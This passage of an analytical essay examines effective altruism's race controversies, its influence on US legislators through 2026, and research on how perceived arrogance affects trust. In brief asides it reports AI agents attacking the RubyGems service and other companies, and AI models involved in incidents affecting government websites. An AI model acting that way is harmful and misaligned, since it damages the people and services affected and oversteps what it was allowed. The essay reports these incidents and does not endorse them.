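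Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that regression is only a tool, whereas transhumanists share the eugenicists' aim of making better humans. The main difference between the two groups is coercion. Bostrom says he rejects eugenics as commonly understood but favours wide parental choice, including some genetic enhancement. Critics of this "liberal eugenics" reply that parents choose under social pressure, and that millions of private choices could still leave disabled people less welcome. This is a serious argument about genetic technology, but it doesn't show that people who favour such choices think some races are inferior.

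The movement's texts are better evidence than its intellectual ancestry, though some are stronger evidence than others. Torres quotes a 2002 paper in which Bostrom imagined humanity evolving into "a less brainy but more fertile species". In the same passage, however, Bostrom pointed out that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution was too slow to matter before other developments made the question irrelevant. Torres also cites an FAQ on transhumanism, written mostly by Bostrom, that rejects the racist assumptions of the old eugenics, but Torres thinks such statements conflict with the rest of the evidence.

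A 2017 chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg is harder to defend. They wrote that IQ and fertility are negatively related in many modern societies, and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the test scores and family sizes of white and non-white Americans. Citing that paper doesn't prove that they shared its assumptions about race, but they could have found newer and better evidence.

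The strongest written evidence is a leaked email from Scott Alexander, whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, has brought many members into the movement. In it he called "human biodiversity", the belief that groups differ in traits such as intelligence for genetic reasons, "probably partially correct", and asked the recipient never to tell anyone. Alexander publicly defends effective altruism and is closer to it than Tegmark or the organisers of Manifest. The email is also much better evidence than Huxley's presidency of a society, because in it Alexander states a belief about race.

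Torres also criticizes MacAskill and others for appearing on Sam Harris's podcast after Harris had defended Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and made similar claims about race and IQ himself. This is weaker evidence, since guests don't necessarily share their host's opinions. But it shows that MacAskill didn't think Harris's views on race were a reason to stay away.

Torres acknowledges that some effective altruists don't hold such views, but says some of the movement's most influential members express, promote or at least tolerate them. The evidence supports this for some people around the movement, mostly in its rationalist and transhumanist parts. The evidence doesn't show that racism led the movement to worry about AI, and the argument that a machine could escape control and kill people doesn't depend on any belief about IQ or race.

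Silva and Oduro go further, arguing that AI-safety researchers leave anti-Black racism out of "safety" because their field has roots in eugenics. Their count of research papers shows the omission but not its cause. The same pattern would appear, without any link to eugenics, if researchers had started out worrying about extinction and left discrimination to the separate field of AI ethics. A better test would compare safety researchers from transhumanist circles with those from computer science departments. If both groups ignored race equally, intellectual roots would be a poor explanation.

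Other critics reject the acronym itself. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan concedes that the term can show outsiders what many people in Silicon Valley take for granted, such as the idea that human minds aren't unique. But Brennan says Torres treats people who share some assumptions as if they shared a creed. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths.

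James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who took part in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), criticise the label from the left. They consider it close to a conspiracy theory and say that each of the philosophies also has a progressive wing. Hughes used to run the World Transhumanist Association, so he is defending his own tradition, but the existence of left-wing transhumanists counts against treating transhumanism as inherently racist.

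### Open discussion and the people it drives away

Effective altruists disagree about whether their community should discuss claims like those in Bostrom's email at all. Supporters of open discussion point out that many of the movement's own ideas once sounded absurd or offensive, such as that a chicken's suffering matters or that computers might kill everyone. Many of them value "decoupling", or judging a claim separately from who makes it and what people usually use it for. In *Thread for discussing Bostrom's email and apology*, one member warned that punishing people who break social norms would drive away the kind of people who created the movement.

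Another member replied that MacAskill had helped to create it and was very good at respecting taboos, since he presents strange conclusions in ways that fit ordinary people's moral intuitions. Opponents of race science also argue that it drives people away and worsens the movement's judgement. People who have to keep defending their own intelligence have less energy for the work, and if they leave, the group loses their knowledge.

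Effective altruists usually ask what difference the answer to a question would make. Whether chickens suffer affects where millions of dollars go, but it is hard to think of a grant that should depend on the average IQ of a racial group, because a bed net protects a child from malaria either way. Discussing race and IQ therefore has a real downside and very little benefit.

Defenders of openness can accept this and still worry that if members learn that one opinion can end a career, they may keep quiet about others, including doubts about a powerful funder's favourite project. That is a good reason not to sack a researcher for asking an unwelcome question, but a much weaker reason to invite someone to a festival, because the organisers must turn down most possible speakers anyway, and those people can still publish what they like.

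People of colour don't all take the same side. In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, Habiba Banu said she found debates about race and IQ "exceptionally emotionally tough" and would mostly stay out of the comments. A Black Nigerian member replied to her post, defending Bostrom's candour. If many people react as Banu did, long threads about race will mostly contain the opinions of those who can discuss it calmly, and readers will underestimate how much the subject hurts others.

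Michelle Graham argued in a 2020 essay that racism in effective altruism and animal advocacy hindered their mission. Her argument makes inclusion a matter of results as well as fairness. If three capable researchers stay away because one colleague keeps bringing up race and IQ, that colleague would have to be extraordinarily good to make up for their absence.

Surveys can't show how often this happens. Rethink Priorities found no consistent sign that non-White members leave faster, but it has too few Black respondents to tell whether Black members do. In a late 2023 follow-up survey, it asked members why they were dissatisfied with the community, and about a fifth of those who answered mentioned justice, inclusion or diversity. That category covers sex and class as well as race, so the figure doesn't show how many were thinking of Bostrom or Manifest.

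In 2026, Lorenz and two colleagues proposed minimum standards for grantees, which would help most with complaints inside organisations. An employee who faced racist remarks from a manager would have somewhere to report them, and the employer could lose its funding if it ignored the report. The standards would do little about cases like Bostrom's email or the speakers at Manifest unless funders extended them to public statements and invitations, which defenders of open discussion would probably resist.

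## How have legislators received effective altruists and their warnings?

Effective altruists' best-known attempt to elect one of their own to Congress ended in a heavy defeat. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had researched AI policy at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Few people in the district had heard of him. Protect Our Future, a political action committee funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, spent about $11 million to help him, an unusually large sum for a House primary. On the movement's forum, Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy urged readers to consider giving Flynn the legal maximum of $5,800.

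Flynn's main opponent was Andrea Salinas, a state legislator whose father had come from Mexico. Oregon had never sent a Latina to Congress. House Majority PAC, a fund close to the Democratic leadership, usually spends its money against Republicans, but it spent nearly $1 million supporting Flynn. This angered Latino House Democrats, whose campaign fund was backing Salinas. The fund's chairman, Ruben Gallego of Arizona, thought the party should be investing in Latino candidates instead of spending against one. Salinas won with about 37% of the vote to Flynn's 18%. Bankman-Fried's committee had spent about $850 for each of the roughly 13,000 votes Flynn received.

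Race was part of this quarrel, since Flynn is white, but the Latino Democrats were objecting to their party's choice of candidate, not to effective altruism's ideas. Voters had other reasons to reject Flynn, who had seldom voted in Oregon and whose rivals accused a cryptocurrency billionaire of trying to buy the seat. He campaigned on preventing pandemics, so his defeat is almost no evidence of how people receive warnings about AI.

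The same committee did better with candidates who already had local support, several of them Black. It spent about $1 million on Valerie Foushee, who won her primary in North Carolina that May. Despite that support, Foushee later became one of Congress's sharpest critics of talk about extinction.

### Fellows in Senate offices

The movement had more success with congressional staff than with candidates. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and few legislators' aides know much about machine learning. Through fellowships, outside organisations find experts, pay their salaries and lend them to congressional offices, usually for about a year. Scientific societies have done this since the 1970s.

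Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and that another Moskovitz and Tuna foundation gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Several new think tanks appeared in Washington at about the same time, and Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that most had links to effective altruism.

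According to Politico, by the end of 2023 funded fellows worked in all three of the Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had picked to help him with AI. Robin Hanson, an economist who used to be an effective altruist, called the funding for such staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". People who disagreed with the movement about AI had hardly any comparable staff in Congress.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had two AI staffers paid for by Open Philanthropy and AI companies. He told reporters that one of the movement's main worries, a biological attack designed with AI, kept him up at night. But he was unwilling to significantly slow American companies while Chinese ones raced ahead. Staffers who write briefings and suggest witnesses can probably influence which issues a senator considers more easily than how he votes.

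Even that much influence is hard to prove, because an office that asks for a fellow to work on dangerous AI may already be worried about it. A fairer test would compare, among the offices that asked for a fellow, those that got one with those that didn't. If the two groups later sponsored similar bills and asked similar questions in hearings, the fellows made little difference.

RAND, a large and long-established think tank, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI that October. Leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties then wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was planning to fund outside research on AI safety. They complained that much of the field's research relied on its own earlier work and had not faced enough criticism from other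 experts. They were asking for better review, which more diverse researchers would not necessarily have provided. Critics of the movement's make-up could still use the complaint, since people who share a background may well miss the same objections.

### A culture clash

Hanson had heard that effective altruists "were having trouble getting through" to legislators, who found them arrogant and out of touch. He thought one reason was that they asked for radical changes to save everyone's life, whereas Washington lobbyists usually ask for something modest, such as a changed definition or a small grant. An AI and biosecurity researcher said that frightening stories can impress a policymaker in the first two meetings, but interest fades if the visitor never proposes a response. Hanson was repeating rumours and the researcher was anonymous, so neither is strong evidence of what legislators thought.

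In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute showed a film on Capitol Hill about AI starting a nuclear war. One of its staff then pressed Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, to restrict the release of open-source models. Lieu had already introduced a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, but he would not commit to the restrictions. He said he believed that the people warning him were sincere, but he was puzzled that very few of them ever asked him to regulate facial recognition because of its bias.

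Some of the movement's allies made this worse. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, said Washington could deal with near-term and existential risks together. He also dismissed questions about racial bias in facial recognition as a "major distraction" based on "cherry-picked examples". A legislator who knew about the federal tests of facial recognition software, or about Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, would have had good reason to doubt Hammond's judgement.

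Foushee, the bluntest of the sceptics, called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction" at a House hearing in October 2023 and said they shouldn't come before concrete problems such as bias and disinformation. Vice President Kamala Harris was more careful in London that November. She called AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks profound dangers that needed global action, then asked whether a young father's wrongful imprisonment because of biased facial recognition was not existential for his family.

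Politico pointed out that Booker, Harris and Foushee are Black, unlike most of the legislators who shared the movement's fears. Three Black sceptics would be unlikely in a random sample, since about one member of Congress in nine was Black, but a reporter writing about a "racial blind spot" doesn't choose sceptics at random. Lieu, who is Taiwanese American, made much the same complaint. Booker, Harris and Foushee were also all Democrats, while the three senators quoted as most worried were two Republicans, Rounds and Mitt Romney of Utah, and one Democrat, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire. These are too few people to separate the effects of race and party.

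Safiya Noble's explanation was that Black legislators naturally focus on AI's near-term harms because Black communities suffer most of them. If she is right, they would be just as sceptical of a Black lobbyist who talked only about extinction, and much more open to a white lobbyist who also brought them a bill on facial recognition.

The Senate also received a direct complaint about race. Fidutam, a civil-society group with over 1,500 members, submitted a statement to one of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, closed meetings where senators consulted experts. In its *AI Insight Forum Statement*, the group argued that effective altruists divert support from people fighting algorithmic injustice and that the movement hasn't fully distanced itself from figures with ties to racism. Fidutam named Nick Bostrom and two men better known for animal advocacy, Nick Cooney and Stijn Bruers. The group exaggerated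 when it called them part of the movement's roots and leadership, since the founders were Ord and MacAskill.

Fidutam was open to work on catastrophic risk. It consulted the Future of Life Institute, put members of a Stanford AI-safety group on its task force, and praised Anthropic. It advised Congress to reject the choice between near-term and long-term risks as a false one. The senators' forums led to a policy roadmap in 2024 but no major law, so it's hard to say whether the statement influenced anyone.

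The movement also met better-funded opposition. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 Politico report, describes months of conversations that IBM and its allies had with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chaired the House task force on AI. Obernolte called licences for the most advanced models "the wrong path" and said more of his colleagues were questioning whether such models were dangerous. Lieu, his co-chair, was willing to believe he should be scared but said he couldn't legislate without knowing what harm he was trying to stop.

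### September 2026

Congress had grown more anxious about AI by the spring of 2026. A House subcommittee discussion in April soon turned to existential fears, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. But the members' worries varied widely. One member was concerned about civil servants giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about AI systems refusing on moral grounds to let American soldiers kill. The last is probably not what an AI-safety campaigner would fear most.

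On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced he had resigned from Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees supported him. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, one said developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible companies would otherwise build the technology first.

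Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Lieu was now promoting a bill, written with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" that a human could use. Gallego, who had opposed the spending on Flynn in 2022 and was now a senator, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which Lieu had also privately suggested to House Democratic leaders. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, who would decide whether to create such a committee if his party won a majority, was undecided.

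The Republicans who controlled both chambers showed much less urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. Critics quoted by Common Dreams complained that there had been almost no hearings on AI, and that the Senate committee responsible for technology had none scheduled for the next four months.

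One senior Democrat, the ranking member of a committee, told Solender anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. A ranking member leads the minority party on a committee, so campaigners would badly need this person's support in a Democratic House. But the same legislator agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, because it would save other committees' staff from having to learn the subject. Coxon's warning may therefore have added to the pressure for a committee without persuading this legislator that extinction was likely.

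More alarming news followed within days. Wimbish and Dayen mention newspaper reports that Anthropic had stopped several efforts by scientists that could have led to biological weapons, and that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems. That weekend, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, and Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Legislators were reacting to these incidents and to the companies' chiefs as well as to Coxon, and it's impossible to say how much each influenced them.

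In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) called a consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year". On 14 September, President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

Trump's officials have attacked effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, the department's head of research, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", as Scribner reports. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, counted groups linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In a memo, the White House accused the movement of preferring shrimp to families, mocking its work on animal welfare, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). In February,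 during a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric".

None of these officials objected to the movement's whiteness. Forlini calls effective altruists an almost perfect political target for Trump, because about 70% of them lean left and they are young, highly educated and easy to portray as an out-of-touch elite.

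The attacks don't seem to have made the public less worried. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The administration's position was also less firm than the slogans suggested. In May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that a growing number of federal agencies and officials were coming to share the safety concerns that Sacks mocked. By the end of September, Trump had agreed on voluntary safety standards with leading AI executives.

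Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published their bill on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the bill would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity. It would also ban systems with warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or change their own workings. Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new federal department had written safety rules, and companies would then need the department's approval before releasing a model.

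Sanders has spent his career attacking billionaires, and he did not need to adopt effective altruism to take its central fear seriously. He argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them build anything more powerful. He was using the warnings as evidence against the companies. This argument worked as well with warnings from Anthropic's staff as it would have with warnings from a Black professor of computer science, and perhaps better, because the staff had nothing obvious to gain from the admission.

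### "Please shut up"

A month later, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that legislators and staff in both parties were losing patience with AI companies and wished their executives would stop talking and just build safe products. The report concerns company chiefs, and many of the complaints wouldn't apply to a researcher at a nonprofit, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that Washington is tired of effective altruists.

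Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said he could hardly imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans" than the AI industry. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Amodei to complain about "panic-inducing commentary". Legislators also disliked that executives both promised prosperity and warned of doom, sometimes at the same event. A nonprofit campaigner who never promised prosperity could avoid that contradiction, but Moreno would probably object to their warnings too.

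The Democrats in the report were angrier about money. Ro Khanna of California said billionaires couldn't be trusted to keep people safe, and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political spending and its data centres. Neither dismissed the danger, and a month earlier Khanna had urged the United States and China to agree on inspections and safety standards for AI.

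Anthropic had also caused some of its own trouble. Amodei went to a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning that the company's models had been involved in incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October and made them public the next evening, a Friday. It then proposed a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, a step it had previously opposed, and later backed away from parts of the bill.

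Such behaviour could still harm effective altruists, because many people associate Anthropic with them. eNCA calls Amodei a key figure in the movement's early days, although he now keeps his distance. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who started Open Philanthropy's work on AI and now works at Anthropic. A legislator who had read about these ties could easily mistake an Anthropic press release for the movement's position.

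Effective altruism has no leader or official spokesperson to correct misconceptions about it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, considers this a good thing even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism says people misinterpret the movement partly because its ideas are strange. He also says it would be false to equate it with AI safety, because global health has received more money for years. That is true of the movement as a whole, but its largest funder gave more to work on catastrophic risks than to global health in 2025.

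### What Black members of Congress have said

The Congressional Black Caucus does not appear to have taken a public position on effective altruism or on the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Its silence could mean indifference, disagreement among its members or a full agenda, so critics shouldn't treat it as a rejection.

The caucus has been much more active on data centres. Trujillo (2026) reports in *AI Technology, Infrastructure Dominate Environmental Discussions at ALC 55* that they were the main subject of the environmental sessions at the caucus foundation's September conference, where speakers wanted stronger regulation to keep energy bills down in Black communities. In July, Jennifer McClellan, the Virginia Democrat quoted by Mollenkamp and Amistoso, argued for legislation to make technology companies pay for the extra electricity. Merino (2026) reports in *House passes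 bill to shield households from data center energy costs* that the House passed a bipartisan bill with that aim on 16 September, eight days after Coxon's resignation.

Even on data centres the caucus is divided. *Black Caucus Groups Take $1.6 Million From Big Tech* (Shaw, 2026) reports that it hopes to agree a position before the new Congress meets in January. Terri Sewell of Alabama, who chairs the foundation's board, has co-sponsored a bill to halt construction until Congress passes safeguards. In Bessemer, a mostly Black city in her district, residents have packed council meetings to oppose a $14 billion project. But some of her colleagues hope data centres will bring jobs and investment. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft have given about $1.6 million since the start of 2025 to two nonprofits that caucus members help to lead.

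Technology companies also pay for access to Black legislators, which is a useful comparison for anyone worried about Open Philanthropy's fellows. Their executives promoted the economic benefits of data centres at the caucus's conferences, and the caucus's aides toured a data centre with a think tank that some of the same companies fund. Shaw doesn't show that the money changed anyone's vote, and Sewell's support for a moratorium suggests that it didn't change hers. Members have a good reason to listen to their voters instead, since 66% of Black respondents in a poll Shaw cites opposed a data centre in their community and only 6% supported one.

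Rep. Valerie Foushee's views seem to have shifted the most. In a February statement from her office, *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic* (2026), Foushee, by then helping to lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, said it was "deeply troubling" that Anthropic was reportedly retreating from important safety commitments under pressure from Hegseth. The statement shows concern about AI safety in a broad sense, but the dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which she could consider serious without believing that AI might end civilisation. She may well still regard AI-caused extinction as science fiction.

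### How often does race come up?

This record includes objections from eleven legislators, counting Harris, who presided over the Senate as vice president. The table groups the objections by their grounds, and some people appear more than once.

| Ground | Legislators | Others | Whom or what they objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or make-up | Booker, Gallego | Fidutam | The technology world; Democratic money for Flynn; effective altruism |
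| Wealth | Khanna, Murphy | Flynn's rivals | AI executives and other technology billionaires; Bankman-Fried's money |
| Ties to AI companies | None | Researchers quoted by Politico | Effective altruism's funders |
| Ideology | None | Hegseth, Michael, Sacks | Effective altruism |
| Extreme or vague predictions | Foushee, Lieu, Obernolte, the unnamed ranking member | Trump | Warnings about catastrophe |
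| Manner | Curtis, Moreno | Hanson | The AI industry; Amodei; effective altruists |
| Neglect of present harms | Booker, Foushee, Harris, Lieu | Noble, Fidutam | The focus on existential risk |

Two of the eleven legislators raised race or demographic make-up. Gallego was defending a Latina candidate in an election that wasn't about AI, and Booker was talking about the technology world in general. None of the eleven criticised effective altruism by name in the remarks recorded here. The officials who criticised it by name worked for Trump, and their complaint was ideological.

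This is weak evidence that the movement's racial make-up has reduced its influence. The table can't rule that out, because a politician who distrusts a group of young white men may not tell a reporter so, and journalists choose whom to quote. Better evidence would come from confidentially asking a random sample of legislators and senior aides why they accepted or turned down particular proposals.

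Race may have affected the movement's standing with legislators more through the complaint about present harms. Three of the four legislators who made it are Black, and Lieu's question about facial recognition suggests how the movement could have lost goodwill. If a more diverse group of campaigners would have brought him a bill on wrongful arrests as well as one on open-source models, then the movement's make-up lost it some goodwill by narrowing what it asked for, even if Lieu didn't care who was asking.

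### Influence all the same

The movement has had far more influence in Washington than one would expect from critics' accounts of its arrogance. In about ten years, its funders helped turn a fear hardly any politicians shared into a subject that dozens raised in a single week. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both now law, deal mainly with the kind of catastrophe the movement warned about.

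How much of this the movement caused is unclear. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom eNCA interviewed at one of the movement's conferences in New York, says nobody would take AI safety very seriously without its early work, though as an attendee he isn't a neutral judge. Advances in AI probably also mattered a great deal. Lieu asked in 2024 what harm he was supposed to stop. By 2026, when he was sponsoring a kill switch, AI agents had attacked real companies, which was evidence that fellows could not have supplied in 2023.

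Influence over what legislators discuss has not yet produced a comprehensive federal law. JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told Common Dreams in September that American protections were completely voluntary. Many Democrats had said they would take up the subject in 2027 if they won a majority. *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, in Tom's Hardware, describes their November result as a sweeping victory, so they will soon have the chance to do so.

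### Unlikely allies

Campaigners have tried to make AI safety look less like the cause of one small group. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence attracted support from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the danger but did not endorse their ban, according to Roll Call. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces Humans First, a campaign aimed partly at Trump's supporters, to effective altruist origins. On 15 September, a week after Coxon's announcement, Sanders addressed the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington on AI legislation.

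In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Civil-rights groups, child-safety campaigners, AI-safety organisations and many Republican state officials had all opposed the ban. They didn't need to agree on which harm was worst, because the ban would have stopped states from acting on any of them. The vote is the best evidence that such a coalition can at least block a law, but a famous speaker or a list of signatures is weak evidence that it can pass one.

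Coalitions can also alienate some of the people a movement wants to win over. A conservative who distrusts effective altruists might listen to Bannon, but his support for a campaign would make many Black Democrats less likely to join it. If critics present Humans First as a front for effective altruists, its conservative supporters may feel deceived.

Data centres offer a more promising basis for working with Black legislators. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new data centres in mid-November. The Congressional Black Caucus will have a record 68 members in the next Congress, 62 of them in the House, so its position will matter. People who fear superintelligence want to slow the growth of computing power, and many residents of Boxtown or Bessemer want fewer turbines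 and smaller electricity bills. A moratorium would help both groups, at least for a while.

The alliance would come under strain once companies offered concessions. Clean power, lower bills and permanent jobs might satisfy many Bessemer residents, but the data centre could still train the kind of AI system that effective altruists fear. Black legislators would then have good reason to ask whether their new allies had ever cared about the neighbourhood.

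## Does seeming arrogant or distant cost a movement influence?

Experts who seem arrogant lose trust, an effect psychologists have measured fairly well. The evidence is less clear on how much legislators care about manner. In experiments, legislators respond more to whether they already agree with a request, how many people support it and whether those people give money. A messenger's race made little difference in most of the experiments that varied it, but none of them concerned AI.

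Suppose a campaigner asks a senator to require safety tests for AI models, and she refuses. She may suspect that his institute hopes to be paid for running the tests, or think he doesn't understand how her committee works. Perhaps nobody in her state has asked for such a law. Or she may like the idea but expect an opponent to say that she takes orders from Silicon Valley eccentrics. The campaigner could ease her suspicion by disclosing who funds him, but that wouldn't lead voters in her state to ask for the law. A movement's whiteness could make each of these problems worse, as could its wealth, its youth or its being based in San Francisco.

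### Doubted motives and doubted competence

Americans doubt scientists' motives more than their competence. Fiske and Dupree (2014), in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*, asked American adults online how society sees people in common jobs. Scientists were rated competent but not warm, like lawyers, engineers and chief executives. Warmth means apparent good intentions, or seeming to be on the listener's side. Live Science's *Americans Respect (But Don't Always Trust) Scientists* reports that teachers, nurses and doctors were rated both warm and competent.

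Fiske and Dupree then asked 52 other people about climate scientists. Few distrusted the scientists outright, but respondents suspected them of wanting research money. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust — and Narrative*, Fiske says people also suspect scientists of wanting to hurt corporations or show their superiority. The sample is tiny, but *‘Follow the science’*, an article on trust during the pandemic, describes a similar pattern in other studies, in which people rate scientists' competence above their benevolence and integrity. If the problem is that people doubt scientists' motives, showing more expertise won't help much.

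*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,034 Americans on intellectual humility, the awareness that one's knowledge may be limited or wrong. A lack of it is close to arrogance. In one study, participants read about a fictional researcher working on treatments for long COVID. Some read a colleague's remark that she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something", others read that she was "not afraid to assert what she knows", and a third group read neither. The table shows how much participants trusted the scientist, on a seven-point scale, in this study and two like it.

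| Topic of the research | Participants | Low humility | Neutral | High humility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long COVID | 317 | 5.62 | 6.17 | 6.43 |
| Talking across political divides | 369 | 5.33 | 5.98 | 6.46 |
| Plant-rich diets and the climate | 371 | 5.30 | – | 6.28 |

The scientist scored 0.55 and 0.65 points lower when she seemed arrogant than in the neutral version. She scored 0.26 and 0.48 points higher when she seemed humble, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Her manner had less effect on whether people believed the research. In the diet study, the arrogant scientist scored nearly a full point lower on trust, but belief in her findings was less than half a point lower. After reading about the arrogant scientist, 21% of participants asked for more information about changing their diet, compared with 36% after reading about the humble one.

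Trusting an arrogant expert less can be sensible. As Koetke and colleagues note, people low in intellectual humility are worse at spotting gaps in their own knowledge, so an expert's manner gives listeners who can't check the expert's work some evidence of its quality.

Some ways of showing humility can make people believe research less, though. In the last study, 679 people read interviews with a scientist about taking a break from social media. Belief in the research was 5.39 after a neutral interview, 4.89 when she described the limits of her results, and 5.02 when she described the limits of her methods. It was 5.32 when she showed humility about herself, for example by admitting that her original prediction had been wrong. None of these approaches clearly raised trust in her. People who warn about AI rely on uncertain forecasts, so a campaigner who explains that uncertainty may seem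 humbler but persuade fewer people.

Taking sides in politics also makes people doubt an expert's motives. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* describes an experiment with nearly 4,000 Americans, in which learning of the endorsement made Trump supporters trust the journal less. It also made them rate American scientists in general as slightly less impartial, while Biden supporters' views of scientists hardly changed. One organisation's politics can therefore damage the reputation of others that share its label, though the damage was much smaller for scientists in general than for the journal.

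### An easy target

People may also reject a cause because they don't want to resemble its supporters. In *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (2013), Nadia Bashir and colleagues found that Americans and Canadians described typical environmentalists and feminists in mostly negative terms, such as "tree-hugger" and "man-hating". In one experiment, about 140 Americans read an article urging them to live more sustainably. They were less willing to do so if the article presented its author as a typical activist, who held rallies outside chemical laboratories, than if it presented him as an organiser of local fundraisers or didn't describe him.

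The article's argument was the same in every version. An opponent can exploit this effect by talking about the activist instead of the policy, as the White House did when it mocked effective altruists for caring about shrimp. But the experiment split only about 140 people among three versions, too few to show how large the effect is. It also measured people's willingness to change their own habits, which may be a poor guide to how they would vote.

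Apparent hypocrisy makes a movement easier to attack. After Al Gore's film about climate change won an Oscar in 2007, a Tennessee think tank publicised his large home electricity bills. Shahzeen Attari and two colleagues found in 2016 that when people read that a climate researcher used a lot of energy at home, they considered the researcher less credible and were less willing to follow their advice on saving energy. A movement that says everyone counts equally invites a similar attack if nearly all its decision-makers are white. Nobody seems to have measured how much influence it would lose as a result.

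### No constituency behind the request

Legislators need votes, so they want to know how many people care about a request. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested what politicians notice about a protest. They recruited 269 Belgian politicians, about 65% of those they approached, and showed each one two invented television news reports, about a minute long, on a demonstration for fairer treatment of asylum-seekers. The reports varied in the worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment of the protesters, four qualities that the sociologist Charles Tilly thought gave protests their power.

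Some versions of the report described more than 5,000 marchers, and others about 500. The marchers either had a single demand or also called for peace in Syria, and they either stayed calm or broke shop windows. The versions also differed in whether a follow-up protest was planned. Afterwards the politicians rated, from 0 to 10, how important they found the issue, how much they agreed with the marchers and how likely they were to act.

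| Quality | Importance | Agreement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness (calm marchers) | 0.03 | **0.38** | 0.12 |
| Unity (a single demand) | **0.28** | **0.35** | **0.35** |
| Numbers (over 5,000) | **0.35** | **0.28** | **0.44** |
| Commitment (more protests planned) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The figures are changes in points, and those in bold are statistically significant. All four qualities together raised agreement from 5.3 to 6.4. The politicians' existing beliefs mattered far more. Predicted agreement was 8.6 for those whose party, region and views most favoured the marchers, and 2.4 for those at the other extreme. Worthiness here meant not breaking windows, so the experiment did not test how politicians respond to marchers who are peaceful but condescending.

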